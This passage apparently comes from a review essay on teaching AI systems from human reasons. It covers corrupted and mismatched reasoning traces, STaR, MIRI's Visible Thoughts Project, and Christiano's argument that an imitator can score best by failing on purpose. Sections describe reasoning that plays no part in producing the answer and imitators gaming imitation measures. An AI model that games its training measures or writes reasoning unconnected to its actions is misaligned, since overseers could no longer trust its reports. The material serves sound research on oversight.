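In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues trained the same model on either about 4,600 long solutions from another reasoning model, QwQ, or short solutions from a public collection. The long solutions include false starts, checks and changes of plan, while the short ones present a finished argument. Training on the long solutions raised the model's AIME score to 40.0%, while training on the short ones lowered it to 13.3%. The short solutions also lowered accuracy on an easier test from 84.8% to 70.4%.

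When tested, the model trained on long solutions averaged about 15,900 tokens per AIME problem, compared with about 700. Some of its advantage therefore came from writing longer answers, and not only from what the examples had taught it. A Go imitator that has to move within a few seconds would miss much of the benefit of this extra length.

### Which part of the reasoning teaches?

Li and colleagues then damaged the 4,600 long solutions in different ways and trained a new model on each version. The table gives the average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

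| Training examples | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Undamaged solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| Two-thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| Two-thirds of the steps deleted | 53.5 |
| Two-thirds of the steps replaced with steps from other problems | 52.0 |

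The model could learn from training examples with surprisingly many wrong numbers, but the steps had to follow from one another. When the steps were shuffled, it learned to use phrases like "Alternatively" and "Wait" but not when to use them, and more than 92% of its answers began with such a phrase, before there was anything to reconsider.

Li and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. Replacing every digit ruined the model, and steps taken from other problems are wrong in content as well as out of place. The model was also already good at arithmetic. Random mistakes don't push it toward any particular false rule, so they probably do little harm as long as enough correct digits remain. A Go commentator who consistently misused a term would do more harm, because all the mistakes would push the model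 toward the same false rule.

Wrong final answers did only modest harm here, and other experiments also found that reasoning can be worth learning from even when it reaches a wrong answer. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 pieces of reasoning with training on only the 421 that had correct answers. Training on the full set led to higher scores, with 50.0% against 43.3% on the 2025 AIME (a difference of two problems out of 30) and 53.3% against 33.3% on another contest. But removing the wrong answers also removed more than half of the examples and most of the long attempts at difficult problems, so the result doesn't show that the mistakes themselves were useful.

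Chandra and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage to training on failed reasoning in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Three models that could solve almost none of the puzzles before training solved between 16% and 21% after training on failed reasoning, compared with between 34% and 38% after training on successful reasoning.

### Reasons taken from a different problem

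A more drastic test is to keep each answer but pair it with the reasoning for a different problem. Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University has run several such experiments. For *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), the group trained models from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The reasoning was a log of A*, a standard search method, listing each square as the search reached it.

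After training on 500,000 mazes, a model that had seen only solutions solved 10.0% of new mazes. A model trained on the correct search logs solved 79.9%. A model trained on logs from other mazes solved 83.3%, even though nothing it wrote before its answers was a valid search of the maze it was solving. On a second type of maze, the model trained on mismatched logs solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct logs.

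Yang and colleagues' agents also learned to solve mazes by copying a search, but they had to choose each move from the search map alone. Valmeekam and colleagues' models could still look at the original maze after writing the log. A log from another maze contains no information about the correct path, so the models must have learned to find the path without using what the log meant. Writing the log may have helped by giving them more computation before they answered, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

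Some mixtures of correct and mismatched logs led to lower accuracy than either kind alone. Adding a few mismatched logs lowered accuracy, but it recovered as they came to make up most of the data. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the logs' consistency matters more than their meaning. One explanation is that a model can learn to use the logs or to ignore them, but struggles when it can't distinguish the logs it should use from those it should ignore. People's explanations are likely to be a similar mixture.

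The maze result doesn't carry over to long arithmetic problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Kambhampati and other researchers trained small models on invented word problems, such as using a list of linked quantities to work out how many organs the animals in a salt marsh have. A program could check every step. On problems that needed fifteen operations, the most in the training data, models trained on correct reasoning answered 98.8% correctly, compared with 24.7% for models trained without reasoning and 19.9% for models trained on reasoning from other problems. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

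The mismatched reasoning did much less harm on easy problems. Models trained on it solved nearly every problem of up to four operations. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that models rely least on their reasoning when they can answer without it. Averaging over easy and hard problems could therefore make the content of the reasoning look unimportant even if it matters for the hard ones. In Go, an imitator might learn to recapture a stone equally well from good or bad commentary, but need accurate commentary to learn to read long ladders.

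Even with correct training data, the models reasoned less reliably on unfamiliar problems. On problems with fifteen operations, only 0.5% of their correct answers came with invalid reasoning. On problems with twenty-three operations, more than any in training, the share was 31.6%. In about half of these cases the arithmetic was right but a step used the wrong quantity, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the mistake.

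Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers widened the gap in some of the maze models. On the second type of maze, the accuracy of the model trained on correct logs rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

### The best lessons were the hardest to read

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, paired questions about short texts with correct or incorrect reasons. A typical question asks where else a man worked while working at a certain university. The correct reason names the relation between the two jobs, such as one falling within the other, and quotes the relevant line. The incorrect reason names the wrong relation and quotes an irrelevant line, but the answer that follows is still right.

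Adding correct reasons to the training answers greatly raised the score of the model Qwen3-1.7B on one task and slightly lowered it on two others. On questions that people had typed into the search engine Bing, the model scored 3% after training on answers alone, 26% with correct reasons and 20% with incorrect ones. On questions about overlapping dates, the scores were 60%, 53% and 64%, and on simple reading exercises they were 98%, 94% and 95%. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, did best on the overlapping dates when trained on answers alone, and did slightly worse with incorrect reasons than with correct ones.

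Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate four kinds of reasoning for the questions about dates, with 25 judging each kind. On a scale of 1 to 5, R1's long reasoning scored 3.3 for helping readers understand the conclusion, and the short correct reasons scored 4.9. But R1's reasoning was the best training material for every model but one, and the short correct reasons were the worst.

This is awkward for Christiano's proposal, which relies on the same justifications to speed up learning and to help people inspect the system. A developer could train on the long reasoning and show users a summary, but would then have to test separately whether the summary reflects what the system did. The ratings also measured how clear people found the reasoning, not how well they could find mistakes in it, which a trainer needs to do.

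### Training on examples before rewards

Good reasons may matter even less when reinforcement learning follows. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on solutions to grade-school math problems. They corrupted the solutions in 360 ways, for example by changing a number in one step and carrying the mistake through to the answer. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct.

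Imitation alone gave 43.6% accuracy with the original solutions and 13.8% when every solution contained a mistake. After reinforcement learning with correct answers as the reward, accuracy was about 60% in both cases, and the worst of the 360 corrupted versions scored only 1.8 points lower than the original. Reinforcement learning without any written examples beforehand reached 35.0%.

The examples could contain almost no useful content. In one version, the model saw only eight three-line examples of addition, all of them wrong. One gave the sum of 655 and 115 as 26. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 69.3%, higher than the 60.7% achieved with thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that the examples teach the form of a solution, and that the rewards teach the model to reason.

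Eight correct examples of the same length led to a score of only 60.9%. A model is unlikely to learn more from wrong sums than from right ones, so the exact scores shouldn't carry much weight. The broader pattern is more convincing, and it favours learning from results wherever someone can check the answers. It applies to a small model that already had some mathematical knowledge and could sometimes solve the problems.

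### Reasons behind rules of conduct

People's reasons are a more natural fit for teaching rules of conduct, because no simple check can establish whether a response was appropriate. Developers can train a model on compliant responses alone, or also teach it why those responses comply. OpenAI's deliberative alignment takes the second approach, teaching a model the text of its safety rules and training it to reason about them before it responds. People write the rules, but a model writes the reasoning used as training examples.

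Training a model on reasons together with actions could have the same advantage that Lampinen and colleagues found in their odd-one-out tasks, where explanations determined which of several rules the agent learned. Suppose a model's training data includes a refusal to explain how to open a locked door. The refusal fits both a rule against discussing locks and one against helping someone enter a home without permission. If the reason given with the refusal is that the user mentioned a neighbour's house, the second rule becomes much more likely. The model should then help someone who is locked out of their own home.

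The experiments with mismatched reasoning show how to test whether the reasons cause such a benefit. A developer could train three models on the same compliant responses, the first with no reasoning, the second with reasoning about the relevant rule, and the third with reasoning taken from a different request. If the third model handled new requests as well as the second, the benefit would have come from writing more text before responding, not from the rules. The test would need many unusual requests, because all three models could handle familiar ones by relying on similar cases they had memorized.

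A model trained to reason about rules could state the right rule and still act on habits it learned earlier, like the Go program that did not act on its corrected sentence. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in such models to the base model, and uses this to make them safer while they are running, without further training.

### Robots and cars

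Recordings of robots usually contain only camera images and the robot's movements, not the reasons for those movements. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) describes a way to add the reasons afterwards. The researchers used several pre-trained models to pick out features of existing recordings, such as the objects in view, and turned these features into a written chain of reasoning for each moment. They then trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, to write the reasoning before predicting the movement.

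The reasoning covers the overall plan, the current sub-task, the next motion and what the robot can see. A trainer could check much of this against the camera image, which isn't possible with a vague remark like "a good solid move" in Go. If a robot reached for the wrong cup, the text might show whether it had misread the instruction or mistaken the cup's position. As in Go, this would work only if the robot's movement followed from the text.

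Writing so much text also slows the robot down. If it writes 100 tokens before each movement and can produce 50 tokens a second, it moves only once every two seconds. Game-TARS, the agent that plays computer games, reduced this delay by thinking only at selected moments. A robot could keep its plan for several movements and update only the parts that change.

Cars have even less time to spare, but their developers have a strong reason to want explanations, because dangerous situations are rare and varied and a car may encounter one unlike anything in its training recordings. NVIDIA designed *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) for these situations. The model combines reasoning with predicting what the car should do. Human labellers and an automatic labelling system provided the reasons for its training. NVIDIA also built an evaluator based on a language model to assess the reasoning, and tested *Alpamayo-R1*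 on a vehicle.

These labels describe someone else's driving, so they share a weakness with the commentary that Lumine's annotators wrote about other people's play. Suppose a driver slows down beside a parked van because it hides the pavement, and a second later a child runs out from behind it. A labeller who has watched the whole recording may write that the driver slowed for the child, even though the driver couldn't see the child yet. A model can't learn to infer that explanation from the camera image, because nothing in the image at that moment reveals a child. If it trains on many such labels, it might learn to report children it can't see, or to give explanations without regard to the image. It could learn that the van is hiding the pavement, and that explanation would also apply to other parked vans.

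## Why human justifications are hard to learn

A driving model can't reproduce the remark "slowed for the child" when its camera shows no child, even if it trains on that remark. Christiano's *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, discusses this kind of problem in "copycat" systems, which predict what their user would do and then do it. Such a system is attractive because it should never do anything its user wouldn't do. Christiano objected that realistic systems can't match a person exactly at any complicated task, and that their closest copy may be nothing like what the user wants.

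### The robot that learns to fail

In Christiano's example, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and the other 5% of the time the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds to do so. It can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

The trainer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. But under several natural measures of imitation, the robot scores best if it fails every time. For example, if the measure is how often the robot does the same thing as the person, a robot that always fails scores 5%, while one that always stacks slowly scores zero.

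Another measure is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If r(a) is the probability that the robot does a, and h(a) is the probability that the person does, the divergence from robot to human is:

divergence = Σ r(a) · ln(r(a) / h(a))

For a robot that always fails, this is ln(1 / 0.05) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0. If the robot stacks the blocks slowly even once in a thousand attempts, the sum includes 0.001 · ln(0.001 / 0), which is infinite. By this measure, a robot that occasionally succeeds is therefore infinitely worse than one that always fails.

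An evaluator creates a weaker version of the same incentive. If Eva sees one attempt by the person and one by the robot and guesses which is the robot's, a slow success always reveals the robot. If the robot always fails, Eva has to guess at random whenever the person fails too, so she is right 97.5% of the time. Under the payoffs in Christiano's game, this raises the robot's average from −1 to −0.95, a small gain that it can get only by failing.

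Discarding the demonstrations that the robot can't copy makes things worse, because the remaining 5% all show failures.

Christiano thought the sensible response was to go back to maximisation. The robot could work out what the person was trying to achieve and pursue that, or it could choose the actions that a rater would score highest as versions of the intended behaviour. Either approach brings back some of the risks that imitation was supposed to avoid. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) treats the problem formally, for learners that can't copy the expert everywhere. Such a learner will make some mistakes, and it has to try things out to discover which ones are serious, because recordings of the person don't show that dropping the blocks is worse than taking ten seconds.

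### Moves chosen for their explanations

Christiano's argument is about actions. The same thing could happen with justifications, and an imitator could come to prefer moves whose reasons are easy to copy, but this is an inference rather than a tested result.

Imagine a position in which a professional captures a stone 95% of the time, explaining which ladder this prevents, and otherwise plays a solid move with the remark "this strengthens my group". The imitator can play both moves. It copies the remark about the solid move perfectly, but its remarks about ladders often name the wrong stones. Let D(m) be the divergence between the imitator's reasons for a move m and the human's reasons for it. The divergence for moves and reasons together is:

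divergence = Σ r(m) · [ln(r(m) / h(m)) + D(m)]

The training loss is lowest when r(m), the imitator's probability of playing move m, is proportional to h(m) · e^(−D(m)). Here h(m) is the human's probability of playing the move, and D(m) measures how far the imitator's justifications for it are from the human's. If D is 3 for the capture and 0 for the solid move, the imitator with the lowest loss captures only 49% of the time. It gives up the better move in about half of these positions because it can't explain the capture properly.

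The usual log loss doesn't create this incentive. It has separate terms for the move and the reason, and an imitator with enough capacity minimises the term for the move by choosing each move as often as the human does, however poor its explanations are. The danger is greater when the imitator is trained against an evaluator.

### Skills that people can't easily put into words

A Go player who picks a move by its shape has to construct the reason afterwards. Even experts who remember each step tend to explain a solution in a different order from how they found it.

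*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) found that a model learned less from people's written reasoning than from another model's. Former mathematics competitors wrote out their thinking on 50 problems in great detail. After training on these solutions, the base model Qwen2.5-32B solved 5.5% of 256 contest problems, compared with 19.3% after training on solutions to the same 50 problems by the reasoning model QwQ. Length accounts for little of this gap, since the human solutions averaged about 2,700 tokens and QwQ's about 3,400.

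The volunteers revised their solutions three times. They first added headings such as "But wait..." to mark obstacles, then changed the solutions to start with special cases. In the last revision, they put the steps in the order someone might discover them, because they had noticed that people often state a conclusion before the steps that led to it. The scores after these revisions were 5.0%, 3.9% and 4.5%. Having a language model edit the final version raised the score to at most 10.0%.

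Errors don't explain why the people's solutions fell short. Du and colleagues also trained the model on 50 of QwQ's solutions with incorrect final answers, and it scored 21.2%. They suspect that the volunteers' differing styles made it hard for the model to find a consistent pattern. QwQ also comes from the same developer as the model they trained, so its writing may have been easier for that model to learn. Fifty solutions are too few to show that human reasoning can't be learned, but the volunteers put far more care into them than most commentators would.

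### Reasons that depend on missing information

*Against mimicry* considers the case where the human has information that the AI system lacks. Christiano didn't think this was a serious problem, because the system can predict what the human will do from its own inputs. This approach works better for predicting actions than for predicting reasons.

Suppose a Go player makes one in ten attacks because the opponent is running out of time, and the imitator sees the board but not the clock. The imitator can still learn to attack about as often as the player does. But if it also has to give reasons, it will learn to write "White is short of time" for a tenth of its attacks, more or less at random. A trainer who reads this learns nothing about the clock or about why the imitator attacked.

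The trainer could add the clock to the imitator's inputs or leave remarks about it out of the training data. Both require someone to notice which reasons depend on information the imitator lacks, and that is harder when a commentator relies on years of experience with a particular opponent.

### Forty words against one move

A justification can also contribute much more to the training loss than the move it is supposed to explain. In a record with a 40-word comment and one move, an average loss of 2 per word gives the comment a total loss of 80, compared with 1.69 for the move in the earlier example, so the move accounts for only 2% of the loss. Reducing the loss on the words by 3% would lower the total more than predicting the correct move with certainty.

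Some of the loss on a justification's words can't be removed, because people can word the same reason in different ways. If a Go commentator has eight equally common ways of saying that a ladder is broken, the average loss on that remark can't fall below ln 8, or about 2.08 nats, even if the imitator always identifies the ladder as broken. The remaining loss does no harm once the imitator has learned how often each wording occurs, but learning those frequencies takes training and capacity that could have gone into predicting the move.

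One remedy is to average the loss over each part separately. With the numbers above, the comment would contribute 2 and the move 1.69, raising the move's share of the loss to 46%. *Balanced Thinking* (Perek, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) tried this on models that answer questions about images, where the reasoning in one training set was on average 150 times as long as the answer. It also reduced the weight on the reasoning from 1 to 0.5 during training and kept the answer's weight at 1. Across three models and two tests, accuracy rose by between 0.15 and 2.4 percentage points, though the smaller gains could easily be due to chance. The models also failed to reach an answer less often. On science questions, the share of one model's outputs with no answer fell from 4.8% to 2.8%.

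*Omne-R1* (2025) goes further and gives each word of reasoning a tenth of the normal weight, so that training puts less emphasis on reproducing the reasoning exactly. Hu and Clune doubled the weight on thoughts in *Thought Cloning*, but their thoughts were short stock phrases. A low weight suits a developer who wants better actions, but it may be a poor choice for one who wants to inspect the reasons, because the model will copy them less accurately.

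Unfamiliar writing remains hard to learn from even when training changes the model's weights. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) found that language models had higher perplexity on people's solutions than on those of other models. Mistral-7B scored 41.3% before training, 43.4% after training on people's solutions to 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems, and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems. GPT-4 also expanded the people's solutions while keeping their style. These versions were much longer than GPT-4's own solutions, but the model trained on them scored only 50.6%, so extra detail can't fully explain why GPT-4's worked better.

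Reasoning in an unfamiliar style can be hard for a model to learn from, even when another model wrote it. *Hint Tuning* reports that a model learned more from its own reasoning than from that of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that uses different notation and a different level of detail. A human's commentary may differ even more from what the imitator would write.

### When the evaluator sees too much

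Justifications help an evaluator, but they also give it many more chances to spot the machine. If a single move shifts the odds that the player is a machine from 1:1 to only 1.1:1, the evaluator can do little better than guess. If each word of a 40-word comment shifts the odds by the same factor, they reach 1.1⁴⁰:1, or about 45:1.

That makes the evaluator better at detecting imitations but possibly less useful for training the imitator. If Eva is right almost every time, Arthur's payoff is close to −1 whatever it writes, so Arthur can't learn from the payoff which of two explanations was slightly more human. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* mentions evidence of this from generative adversarial models, where the network that produces examples and the network that tries to tell them from real ones have to stay roughly equal in ability. A trainer could begin with a weak evaluator and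 strengthen it as the imitator improves, or have the evaluator give detailed feedback instead of a single verdict.

*TraceForge* (2026) describes a system that imitates a model's reasoning rather than a person's. A generator learns from 10,000 conversations to write the reasoning that the model Qwen3.8-Max would have written. A critic learns to tell real reasoning from generated reasoning, and the generator then trains to produce reasoning that the critic classifies as real. But the generator is given the final answer before it writes, so the critic can classify its reasoning as real even though that reasoning played no part in reaching the answer.

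### Meeting halfway

Christiano's own remedy was the game with Eva, in which Hugh adapts to Arthur but must always complete the task. If the task is stacking blocks, Hugh can no longer knock the pile over, but he slows down to ten seconds to match Arthur. Arthur can then imitate Hugh perfectly by stacking the blocks slowly, and would give himself away if he failed.

The game still fails if the two have no method in common. Christiano made this precise by imagining that Eva divides all the ways of completing the task into two sets, H and A, and attributes those in H to Hugh and those in A to Arthur. Training fails if Eva can learn a division for which:

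- Hugh can't learn to complete the task in any of the ways in A.
- Arthur can't learn to complete it in any of the ways in H.

Christiano says that if Eva can't learn such a division, the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do the task. In the earlier Go example, H contains explanations that use the word "heavy" and A contains more concrete ones. This division doesn't stop the training, because Hugh can learn to give concrete explanations.

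The intersection can be much weaker than either player. It can't do anything that Hugh can't do, so a program that already plays better than its teacher gains little. Christiano hoped to overcome this by bootstrapping, in which people use AI systems to give better demonstrations for the next system, but he was unsure how often that would work.

Justifications are also hard to learn because someone has to decide what counts as completing the task. If Hugh only has to play a strong move, he can justify every move as "a good solid move", which Arthur will easily copy without learning anything. The task therefore has to include giving an informative reason, and Eva has to be able to recognise one. Even then, the reason Arthur can copy may not be the one that led Hugh to his move.

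### Reasons that follow a fixed procedure

People's reasons are easier to learn when every example uses the same method. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, studied the task of deciding whether two numbers in a company's documents refer to the same fact. The method is always to find the two numbers, work out what each measures, match the names and dates, and decide. Eight professional annotators wrote reasons for 10,000 examples, and two financial experts checked them.

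An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these examples had an F1 score of 57.6, a measure that counts both missed matches and false ones. The same model trained on 100,000 examples with only answers scored 52.2, though the two had almost the same accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that reasons written by people can replace a large number of answers without reasons.

However, 1,000 reasons gave most of the benefit of 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the F1 score was 78.4 for the model that started with all 10,000 reasons, 77.2 for one that started with 1,000, and 74.3 for one that started with none. Making a quarter of the 1,000 reasons wrong didn't lower the score.

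Pang and colleagues then had a large language model write 1,000 reasons, using a description of the four steps and two examples written by people. On company annual reports, these reasons led to an F1 score of 83.6, compared with 83.2 for the 10,000 human reasons. People still had to supply the procedure, but that takes far less work than explaining thousands of cases.

Reading a ladder in Go follows a fixed procedure, so a trainer could specify a template for it. There is no fixed procedure for deciding which of several fights matters most, because the considerations differ from one position to the next. Pang and colleagues exclude tasks of this second kind from their claim.

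### Letting the model write its own reasons

Another approach keeps the human's answer and has the model find a reason for it. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) began with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and ten examples of reasoning about common-sense questions. The model wrote a reason and an answer for each of 9,741 training questions. The researchers kept the reasons that led to the right answer, trained the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model.

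A model can't learn from questions it always gets wrong, so Zelikman and colleagues showed it the right answers to those questions and asked it for a reason that led to each answer. They then removed the hint and added the reason to the training data as if the model had produced it without the hint. The final model answered 72.5% of new questions correctly, compared with 68.8% when trained without these extra reasons. Training GPT-J on the answers alone gave 60.0%.

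The method produces reasons that suit the model, since the model wrote them. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) lists two drawbacks of human annotation, which are that people write text the model would be unlikely to produce and that they can't show it how to solve problems they can't solve themselves. In a small comparison by Zelikman and colleagues, crowd workers also preferred GPT-J's reasons to human ones for the same answers. The researchers took this as a sign that good explanations are hard to get from people, not that GPT-J reasons at a human level.

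Checking only the answer lets some bad reasons through. If each question has five choices and a model reasons correctly about 40% of the questions and guesses the rest, it will get another 12% right by chance. About 23% of the reasons it keeps will be worthless. With two choices, the figure is 43%. Zelikman and colleagues identified this as an open problem and found that sampling more varied attempts made it worse. The model must also be able to reason a little at the start. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't improve this way even at addition.

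Like the thoughts that the Game-TARS agent rewrote, these reasons are no longer the human's. An imitator may therefore match a professional's moves without having considered what the professional considered.

### Matching the reasons to the learner

A reason that one model can learn may be too difficult for another. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long solutions, with many checks and changes of plan, with short ones. They also compared solutions by a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those by a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives average scores on five tests for models in the Qwen2.5 family.

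| Learner's parameters (billions) | Long solutions | Short solutions | Larger teacher | Smaller teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest models did better with short solutions and a weaker teacher, while the larger ones did better with long solutions and a stronger teacher. Small models specialised in mathematics had less trouble with the harder material, which suggests that background knowledge matters as well as size. For the 3-billion-parameter model, mixing one long solution with every four short ones gave a score of 45.9, better than either kind alone.

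*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated these experiments and also compared the learners' scores with their scores before training, which the original experiments had not done. In most cases, training on the teacher's solutions had lowered the learners' scores, so the table mainly shows which solutions lowered them less. The original experiments had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removed the stronger teacher's advantage of solving more problems.

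Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose puzzles on which the teachers were much better than the learners, and trained the learners on every correct solution from each teacher. The smallest learners still did better with the smaller teacher on eight of the eleven puzzles where training helped. When the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning rather than in size, the pattern appeared on only two of ten puzzles. Where one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its learners did at least as well as the other's, largely because it supplied more correct solutions.

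Later findings are mixed. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) reports that other researchers found small models get much worse after training on even a few long solutions, which is hard to reconcile with the success of the one-to-four mixture. A trainer collecting commentary on Go would benefit from testing a small sample on the model they intend to train before paying for more, and from including a version trained on the moves alone for comparison.

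### The Visible Thoughts Project

The Visible Thoughts Project was the most ambitious attempt to collect human reasons for use in AI safety research, but it ended before it could establish whether a model can learn them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, announced the project in November 2021. MIRI hypothesized that training language models to produce visible thoughts would make them easier to understand, and perhaps more capable.

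MIRI chose interactive stories, in which a player types what a character does and a "dungeon master" writes what happens next. Language models were already good at prose, and MIRI thought an introspective author could report how they planned a passage. In its example, the player's character hears a shout at a magical academy. Before writing the next passage, the author notes that the shout came from Morven, a student attacking a zombie, and that the character's roommate, Lior, knows Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie. In the passage, Lior recognises the voice and hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire.

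Each step would have about 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of story. Writers would use different brackets to separate thoughts about events in the story from thoughts about the plot and from facts to remember later. MIRI planned to train a model in reason-first order, with one mode to predict the next thought and another to write the next passage from the story so far and that thought. Because each mode has its own loss, the longer thoughts wouldn't outweigh the story in training. The researchers would then check whether people who read the thoughts could predict the story, and whether changing a thought changed what happened next.

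A complete story would have about 1,000 steps, run to 300,000 words and take two months of skilled work. MIRI wanted about 100 stories, which it estimated would total 30 million words and take 20 author-years to write. It set aside $1.2 million, offering $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and $1 million to anyone who could organise the production of 100 more.

Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that depend on people being able to understand an AI system's thoughts. He and Yudkowsky still wanted evidence on whether current systems could work through readable intermediate steps. Soares acknowledged that the project would not show how the model produced its thoughts and stories internally. He and Yudkowsky also hoped the prize would attract someone who could run large projects, the kind of person MIRI thought it lacked most.

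MIRI had tried to build the dataset privately in mid-2021 and found progress too slow. The public version was also slow. In March 2023, MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes and began paying new authors $10 a step, half the original rate. In May 2024, it announced that it was closing the project (MIRI, 2024). It had not obtained the kind of dataset it wanted or found an organiser to build it. Machine learning had also changed, so a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be useful.

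The closure is evidence that written thoughts are expensive to collect, but it leaves open whether a model could have learned from them. Speech might have been much cheaper. At 150 words a minute, one person could say 30 million words in about 3,300 hours, which is less than two years of full-time work. ByteDance later had players speak their thoughts aloud for Game-TARS, though it then replaced many of those thoughts.
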